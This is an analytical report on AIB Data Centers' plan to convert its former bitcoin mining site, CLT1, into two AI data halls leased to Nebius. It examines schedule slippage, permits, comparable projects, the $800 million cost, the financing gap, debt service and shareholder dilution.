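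The accounts suggest that most of the old equipment was still working at that point. The site had averaged about 36 MW in the first quarter, and customers paid about 6.3 cents per kWh. Two weeks at those rates would bring in about $760,000, almost all of AIB's reported third-quarter revenue of $800,000. Serious dismantling therefore probably began no earlier than late September.

AIB had started decommissioning by 22 October, according to Quartr. The board approved the permanent wind-down and redevelopment on 11 November.

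That decision may add to AIB's reported losses. The company had warned in August that a formal plan could lead to write-downs, faster depreciation and removal costs. Its property and equipment had a book value of $8.8 million at the end of June, which limits how much it can write off. The write-downs themselves would not use cash.

AIB may recover a little money by selling the containers. It sold nine older ones in early 2025 for $132,000, or about $14,700 each. At that price, the 60 newer ones would bring in about $880,000.

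### Which promised dates cover the same work?

AIB has given several dates for CLT1, but its May promise concerned a different project from the later ones.

| When AIB gave the date | What it promised | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2026 | Design and installation of a new data-center shell | Within nine months, or by late February 2027 |
| 20 October 2026 | Two 25 MW halls | Both in the fourth quarter of 2027 |
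| 22 October 2026 | Two 25 MW halls | August and December 2027 |
| 16 November 2026 | Two 25 MW halls | Fourth quarter of 2027 and first quarter of 2028 |

The May date comes from the press release in BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure's filing. That date was for a shell, and AIB didn't promise that a tenant could use it by then. AIB had letters of intent for only 25 MW of IT capacity, half of what Nebius has since contracted for. AIB's plans for the site had been smaller still when it reported its 2025 results. Quartr described them as an expansion from 40 MW to 50 MW.

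The Nebius halls are therefore not most of a year late. But in the spring AIB also expected its first AI revenue in early 2027, so it must have planned to open the shell soon after finishing it. Its first AI customer will now arrive at least half a year later than it expected.

The October and November dates all refer to the Nebius halls. The 20 October target comes from a presentation AIB submitted to the US securities regulator, as EconoTimes reported. The August and December dates come from Quartr's automated summary of an investor update two days later. AIB's managers may have given the dates when they hoped to finish building, with the later quarter allowing time for tests. The presentation is the better guide to what AIB was prepared to promise in writing.

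The first hall's target is the same as in that presentation. The second hall's target slipped by one quarter in less than four weeks, according to EconoTimes's report on the November results. If the August date was also a real target, the first hall has slipped by one to four months.

Quartr also reported that AIB designs its sites for delivery within 12 to 15 months of signing a contract. Counting from the announcement on 30 September 2026, delivery would fall in the fourth quarter of 2027. The first hall would just meet this target, while the second would take 15 to 18 months. AIB has never completed an AI data center, so it has not yet shown that it can build one this quickly.

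### Permits and local opinion

AIB Data Centers says the site's zoning already allows industrial and data-center use, which removes one common obstacle, but the company still needs permission for the buildings. A project like CLT1 usually requires building, electrical and fire approvals, a plan to control stormwater during earthworks, and an air permit for the generators. In October Quartr described the local permits as in process, and in November EconoTimes listed permits among the conditions for meeting the schedule.

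Neither account mentions local objections to CLT1. The site has been in industrial use since 2022, so neighbors are used to machinery there. The generators would be the most noticeable change because they make noise and fumes during tests.

A much larger campus nearby could attract more attention. Data Center Map lists nine phases of the campus, called TigerDC SC1, within about 2.2 miles of CLT1, the nearest 0.79 miles away. A directory entry doesn't mean that a project has been approved or that construction has begun. If the campus goes ahead, it might lead the county to tighten its rules for all data centers, and would compete with AIB for electricians and pipefitters.

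The wider debate in South Carolina is about other projects. WTMA's *South Carolina emerges as one of top states for data centers* (2026) reported in July that local skepticism persisted despite the industry's growth. Knight's *A conversation about data centers* (2026) reported that Gaffney, a city in the next county, has made developers put more thought into their applications without banning data centers.

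National polls are less favorable to developers. In a March Gallup survey cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71 percent of US adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. The same site cites a Pew survey from the summer in which 54 percent said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January. These polls suggest that AIB shouldn't count on public support if it ever needs a contested approval, though they don't measure what people in Moore think of an existing industrial site.

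### How long have other conversions taken?

Core Scientific's converted bitcoin site in Marble, North Carolina, is again the best comparison. Two of its halls had 37 MW of IT capacity 21 months after Core Scientific announced the project, and the company had handed over the full 65 MW after 23 months.

If AIB took 23 months from the September announcement, it would finish CLT1 at the end of August 2028, five months after its target quarter ends. But CLT1 is smaller than Marble, and scaling Marble's 23 months down in proportion to capacity gives about 18 months. AIB would then finish at the end of March 2028, just within its target.

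The proportional estimate is probably too optimistic. Permits, design and equipment deliveries take almost as long for 50 MW as for 65 MW. Core Scientific was also a much larger company with more experience running data centers. But it was converting several sites at once, which may have slowed the work at Marble.

Hyperscale Data is taking a more gradual approach at a former factory it owns in Michigan. It has been converting the 617,000-square-foot building for AI-type computing and colocation since 2025, and has since stopped mining bitcoin there, according to Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center*. The site has 30 MW of capacity, which the company plans to expand to 340 MW. Hyperscale Data already had a large building, whereas AIB has to build two new ones. AIB has also given up its old income more than a year before the first hall is due.

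Nebius's rented site in Vineland, New Jersey, shows how equipment can arrive long before it adds any capacity, although that site is not a conversion. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the first 50 MW came into use around early 2026. A satellite image from July showed additional chillers on the ground that did not appear to be connected, so Epoch AI kept its estimate at 50 MW. Nebius later postponed further stages of the project to 2027.

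### Could the first hall open by the end of 2027?

AIB had about thirteen and a half months left when it published its November schedule. For a hall of this size, a builder might need two months for earthworks and foundations, three or four for the structure, and another three or four to install the electrical and cooling equipment. Testing could add one or two months, for a total of nine to twelve months. These are rough figures, and some of the work can overlap.

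AIB would therefore have to start the foundations between January and the end of March 2027 to finish the first hall by 31 December. To meet the August target, it would have had to start by about the end of November 2026. It was still waiting for permits in mid-November, so the August target was probably already unrealistic.

Work had barely begun by the end of June, when AIB had recorded $400,000 of construction in progress and paid for none of it. Since then, according to Quartr, it has ordered the critical equipment with long delivery times, paid deposits and secured places in the manufacturers' queues. It has also contracted for the fit-out alongside the main building work. Quartr's summary doesn't name the main building contractor.

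The early orders matter because large generators and switchgear often take a year or more to arrive. If a generator ordered in October 2026 arrived 12 months later, AIB would have about two months to connect and test it before the end of 2027. A three-month delay would push the first hall into 2028 even if the building was ready.

AIB can save time by using prefabricated parts. A factory can assemble a complete electrical room or pumping unit while builders lay the foundations, and a crane can then lower it into place. In May, before it had a contract for CLT1, AIB promoted modular construction as part of its approach. This method works best if the design stays fixed, so Nebius could cause delays by choosing a new generation of chips with different cooling needs after the factory has started work.

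Building in two stages also helps, because crews can move from the first hall to the second and AIB can begin collecting rent before the whole site is complete. Digi Power X (2026), another crypto-mining company moving into AI, has split its colocation project at Columbiana, Alabama, into two phases. At CLT1, however, both halls will probably share the main power equipment and fiber routes, which AIB must finish before opening either hall, so a serious delay to the first would probably delay the second too.

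Financing could be the first cause of such a delay. In October AIB aimed to arrange it within two months. A deal by late December would still allow foundations to start in the first quarter of 2027. If the money came in May 2027, a 9-to-12-month build would finish between February and May 2028. AIB would also have to be drawing some power from the new supply by mid-June 2027, when the utility may gain the right to cancel.

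## How will AIB pay for the construction?

AIB expects CLT1 to cost about $800 million, or 31 times the cash it had at the end of September 2026. It plans to borrow most of that against Nebius's future rent and to raise much of the rest from investors in preferred equity. It had secured neither when it reported its results on 16 November, and it had announced no financing by early December.

### Is $800 million a realistic cost?

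AIB's August presentation gave no cost for CLT1. The $800 million estimate comes from AIB's investor update of 22 October, according to Quartr's *AIB Data Centers Investor update summary* (2026). That is $16 million per megawatt of IT capacity, or $12.3 million per megawatt of utility power.

That price should cover much more than a bare building. Liquid cooling for very dense racks and generators for the full load add to the cost, and the estimate may also include interest during construction. If it includes the fit-out too, the fit-out charge that Nebius pays will fund part of the total.

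AIB's earlier plans implied a similar figure. In June, a fact sheet under the company's old name, BlockchAIn, listed a five-year spending target of $9.9 billion and a pipeline of 715 MW. If the pipeline was measured in utility power, the target averaged $13.8 million per megawatt, or $900 million for a 65 MW site. CLT1 should cost less than average because it already has a power line.

AIB has no completed AI project to check the estimate against. A 10 percent overrun would add $80 million, more than three times the company's cash at the end of September.

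### Where the money from the June share sale went

In June AIB sold 38.3 million new shares at $1.65 each, raising $63.25 million. The underwriter, Lucid Capital Markets, took a 6 percent fee, and AIB reported receiving $59.0 million after that and other expenses. The company told investors it would use the money for working capital, growth investment and general corporate purposes, which left it free to spend on sites other than CLT1.

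AIB had $52.8 million in cash on 30 June and $25.5 million on 30 September. The September figure includes restricted cash, which a company can use only for specified purposes, so AIB may have had less to spend freely. Its cash fell by at least $27.3 million in a quarter when it lost only $4.8 million.

The Texas site probably explains most of the difference. AIB bought it in September for $17.2 million and reported no traditional debt at the end of the month, so it very likely paid in cash. The table reconstructs the quarter on that assumption.

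| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash on 30 June | $52.8 million |
| Purchase of the Texas site | −$17.2 million |
| Net loss | −$4.8 million |
| Everything else | about −$5.3 million |
| Cash and restricted cash on 30 September | $25.5 million |

The last $5.3 million may include the deposits that AIB had paid on equipment for CLT1 by 22 October. Some of it probably also went toward old bills, since AIB owed about $6.5 million in payables, accrued expenses and other current liabilities at the end of June. A net loss is a rough guide to cash spending because it includes depreciation, but AIB's depreciation was only about $250,000 a quarter earlier in the year.

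AIB therefore appears to have spent 29 percent of the net proceeds of its share sale on a site without a customer, in the month it announced the Nebius agreement. The purchase gave it more contracted power to offer other tenants, but left less money for CLT1.

AIB can pay for only a very small part of CLT1 itself. If it kept losing $4.8 million a quarter until the end of 2027, its losses would total $24 million, almost all the cash it had in September.

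### How the financing would fit together

The first money comes from Nebius's prepayments. AIB could use them to order equipment before a lender had finished its checks, and would presumably pay no interest on them.

The largest planned source of funding is $500 million to $600 million of project debt. The project subsidiary, AIB CLT1 LLC, would be the borrower, so lenders could take security over its property and contracts without becoming involved in AIB's other sites. If the project failed, lenders would normally have little or no claim on the parent company unless it had given a guarantee.

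One Blockchain, a different AIB subsidiary, signed the electricity agreement, and AIB does not mention the agreement when describing what AIB CLT1 LLC will hold. Lenders will probably want AIB to transfer the agreement to AIB CLT1 LLC, or want Lockhart Power to promise to keep supplying the site if they take it over.

AIB can't receive $550 million as soon as it signs a loan, because a construction lender usually pays in stages, after an engineer confirms that the builder has completed the previous stage. The lender also normally expects the owner to put money in first, so that the owner takes the first loss.

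The remaining outside money would be $100 million to $150 million of preferred equity. AIB discussed a low-teens percentage return each year. During construction, when the project has no rent, AIB would probably add this return to what it owes the investors instead of paying it in cash ("payment in kind"). The investors might also receive 10 to 20 percent of the project's "upside", the profit left after their fixed return.

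AIB has changed its approach since June. The fact sheet described a partnership in which institutional investors would fund most of the construction, AIB would earn fees for managing it, and the investors would take 70 percent of the value created. AIB also aimed to keep debt "well below" 75 percent of cost. By October, AIB was reporting that potential financiers had indicated it could raise 70 to 80 percent of the cost at a high-single-digit yield. The new plan would leave AIB with more of the profit but much more debt.

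### How large is the gap?

The table shows how much money AIB would still need at the bottom, middle and top of its ranges, assuming Nebius prepays 12 months of rent, as in the August lease terms, at $150 per kilowatt per month.

| | Bottom of ranges | Middle | Top of ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project debt | $500 million | $550 million | $600 million |
| Preferred equity | $100 million | $125 million | $150 million |
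| Still needed for an $800 million project | $200 million | $125 million | $50 million |
| Still needed after a $90 million prepayment | $110 million | $35 million | None; $40 million spare |

In the middle case, AIB would have to find $35 million, more than the cash it held in September. At the bottom of the ranges, it would need $110 million. AIB can avoid putting in more money only if Nebius prepays a large sum and AIB raises close to the maximum from other investors.

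Quartr reported that AIB told investors the balance would be equity and that project equity was already invested. AIB's own cash can't account for much of this. Excluding the Texas purchase, at most about $10 million of its third-quarter spending could have gone into CLT1, and all the company's property and equipment had a book value of only $8.8 million in June. AIB may be counting Nebius's payments as equity, or asking investors to value a site with a signed power agreement at far more than it cost. Lenders sometimes accept a site's appraised value as part of the owner's contribution, but AIB would still need cash to pay its builder.

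If AIB spends prepaid rent on construction, it will need another way to pay interest while Nebius uses up its rent credit. At 8.5 percent, interest on a $550 million loan would cost about $47 million a year. AIB would need to set that money aside or spread the credit over several years.

EconoTimes reported in November that Northland Capital Markets was advising on the project debt and preferred equity, and that Bank Street Group was the capital adviser. Advisers look for investors and help negotiate terms, but being appointed does not commit them to provide any money. AIB aims to complete the financing by about 22 December, the end of its two-month target.

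An earlier attempt to raise money may have failed. In its second-quarter accounts, AIB Data Centers listed $181,000 of unusual legal and professional costs under "terminated financing; advisory fees". The company did not say what the financing was for. The share sale in June may have replaced it.

### Can the rent repay the debt?

AIB expects to earn an average of at least 11 percent of CLT1's cost each year, or at least $88 million. If $88 million is the average after running costs and the rent rises 3 percent a year, AIB's income would start at about $74 million and reach about $103 million in the twelfth year.

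Suppose AIB borrows $550 million at 8.5 percent and raises $125 million of preferred equity at 13 percent. If AIB raised all the preferred equity at the start of 2027 and paid no cash return for 15 months, the amount it owed those investors would grow to:

$125 million × 1.13^1.25 = about $146 million

Their return would then cost AIB $19 million a year. In the first full year, AIB would also owe $47 million of interest on the debt. The $66 million total would leave about $8 million to repay the loan principal.

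Repaying all the debt in equal instalments over 12 years would take:

$550 million × 0.085 ÷ (1 − 1.085⁻¹²) = about $75 million a year

This is slightly more than the project's estimated first-year income, before the preferred investors receive anything. Over the 12 years, the lenders would receive about $900 million of the project's $1.06 billion in income. The remaining $160 million or so would repay the preferred investors' $146 million but leave almost nothing for their 13 percent return.

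AIB could make smaller repayments at first because the rent would rise. The project would probably still owe a large sum when the initial lease ended, unless its income was well above AIB's 11 percent minimum. AIB would then have to refinance that debt, sell the site or rely on Nebius to renew the lease.

AIB is more optimistic about a sale. It told investors that completed data centers might be worth 15 to 20 times their yearly operating income, which would value CLT1 at $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. At either price, AIB could repay its lenders and preferred investors and make a large profit. But the 12-year agreement would bring in only 12 times its average yearly operating income, even without discounting the later years. A buyer paying 15 times would be counting on Nebius to stay longer, or on another tenant to pay a similar rent for 12-year-old halls.

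### Why lenders care about the tenant

Lenders can't rely on AIB's existing business to repay a loan, because AIB has closed its only source of revenue. They could take over the halls if AIB defaulted, but a data center is worth much less without a tenant. Once the site is working, repayment will depend mainly on whether Nebius pays its rent.

TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner in New York State, solved a similar problem with Google's help. In August 2025 it agreed to lease more than 360 MW to Fluidstack, a private neocloud, for ten years. The contracts were worth about $6.7 billion, but Fluidstack was too small for lenders to rely on it for that much rent. Google agreed to back about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. In October 2025 TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion through bonds paying 7.75 percent.

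In return for this support, Google received warrants, or rights to buy shares, that could give it about 14 percent of TeraWulf.

Applied Digital, which began by hosting bitcoin miners, is a closer comparison for CLT1 because its tenant is a large listed neocloud. It leased 250 MW in North Dakota to CoreWeave under a 15-year contract worth about $7 billion, according to StatementDog's *Applied Digital Corp (APLD) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, and CoreWeave later expanded the lease to 400 MW. The original contract averages $1.87 million per megawatt a year, close to the $1.76 million that AIB's estimates imply for CLT1. In November 2025, Applied Digital sold bonds at 9.25 percent interest to help pay for that campus, 1.5 percentage points more than TeraWulf had paid a month earlier.

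The two companies differ in other ways, so Google's support may not explain the whole gap. But an extra 1.5 percentage points of interest on a $550 million loan would cost AIB more than $8 million a year, a large sum for a project with so little income left after financing costs.

AIB has not disclosed a guarantee from a company like Google, and any support for the rent would probably come from Nebius's parent company. Google backed a sum equal to almost half of Fluidstack's rent. Similar support for CLT1, where the total rent is an estimated $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion, would cover roughly $530 million to $670 million, about as much as AIB wants to borrow.

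Nebius is a stronger tenant than Fluidstack was. Its third-quarter adjusted EBITDA was about five times the estimated annual rent at CLT1, but lenders will also notice that its spending on new equipment was much higher.

Lenders offered Nebius more than it needed for its own $775 million loan in July, led by the Japanese bank MUFG, according to The Next Web's *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*. But working chips and another customer's payments secured that loan, whereas lenders at CLT1 would have a claim on halls that AIB has not built and on rent from Nebius.

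Construction would be risky for lenders even with a perfect tenant, because Nebius can leave if AIB's delays meet the contract's conditions. Lenders often ask the developer to guarantee that it will finish the project and pay for any overrun, but AIB's guarantee would be worth little against a $550 million loan. AIB may instead have to offer a fixed-price building contract, insurance or a large reserve, each of which would add to the cost.

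AIB has a tenant but still needs money for construction. Other developers have funded early construction separately. Macquarie supplied the initial funding for Applied Digital's second North Dakota campus, according to AllMind AI's *APLD Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Giga Energy broke ground on a 60 MW site in Texas in July 2026 and announced a tenant in November, according to EconoTimes' *Giga Energy Secures About $1 Billion Lease for Texas AI Data Center* (2026). Giga expects that site to be ready in spring 2027, while AIB aims to have CLT1's first hall ready in the fourth quarter.

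### What AIB's share price means for dilution

AIB says it does not plan to sell common shares in the listed company to complete CLT1. Such a sale would heavily dilute existing shareholders because AIB's market value is small compared with the project's cost. The database Boardroom Alpha lists that value as $99 million, without a date. With 76 million shares outstanding, that is about $1.30 a share, 21 percent below the price in the June sale.

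The next table shows the effect of selling enough shares to fill the $35 million or $125 million gap in the middle case above, before fees. The highest share price in it is double the June sale price.

| Share price | New shares to raise $35 million | Existing holders would keep | New shares to raise $125 million | Existing holders would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | 27 million | 74 percent | 96 million | 44 percent |
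| $1.65 | 21 million | 78 percent | 76 million | 50 percent |
| $3.30 | 11 million | 88 percent | 38 million | 67 percent |

A rise in the share price would therefore make it easier for AIB to fill a funding gap without selling much of the company. A fall would make this harder, and could come just when AIB needed the money, since investors would probably sell if it failed to arrange its project debt.

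AIB's existing commitments to issue shares are small by comparison. Lucid and its designees hold warrants to buy 1.5 million shares at $1.815 each, which would bring AIB $2.8 million if they exercised them all. AIB has also set aside 7.5 million shares for staff and directors. One Blockchain's former owners could receive another 3.9 million shares if AIB meets an earnings target for 2026, but it has almost no chance of doing so.

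AIB Data Centers has told investors that its shares are cheap. In August it compared its market value of about $2 million per operating megawatt with a median of $26 million for seven other companies, including TeraWulf at $26 million and Hut 8 at $15 million. AIB defined operating megawatts as energized capacity and used share prices from 28 July, when it had switched off its only site. It also left out debt, which has paid for much of the other companies' growth.

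Raising money through the project instead of the listed company would also reduce shareholders' claim on the project's profit. They would keep the same percentage of AIB, but AIB would own less of that profit. If CLT1 were worth $1.3 billion when complete, about $620 million would remain after repaying $550 million of debt and $146 million of preferred equity. A 10 to 20 percent share of that for the preferred investors would be worth $62 million to $125 million.

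AIB now has more freedom to sell shares if it changes its plans. AIB Data Centers reported that it had agreed in its June underwriting agreement not to issue more shares for 90 days, with some exceptions. That period ended on 6 September, along with similar limits on sales by its directors, officers and largest shareholders. A 180-day ban on "variable rate transactions", which typically let a company sell shares at prices that move with the market, runs until 5 December. After that, AIB could sell shares gradually if the project financing arrived late or fell short. It may also need new equity for its other sites.
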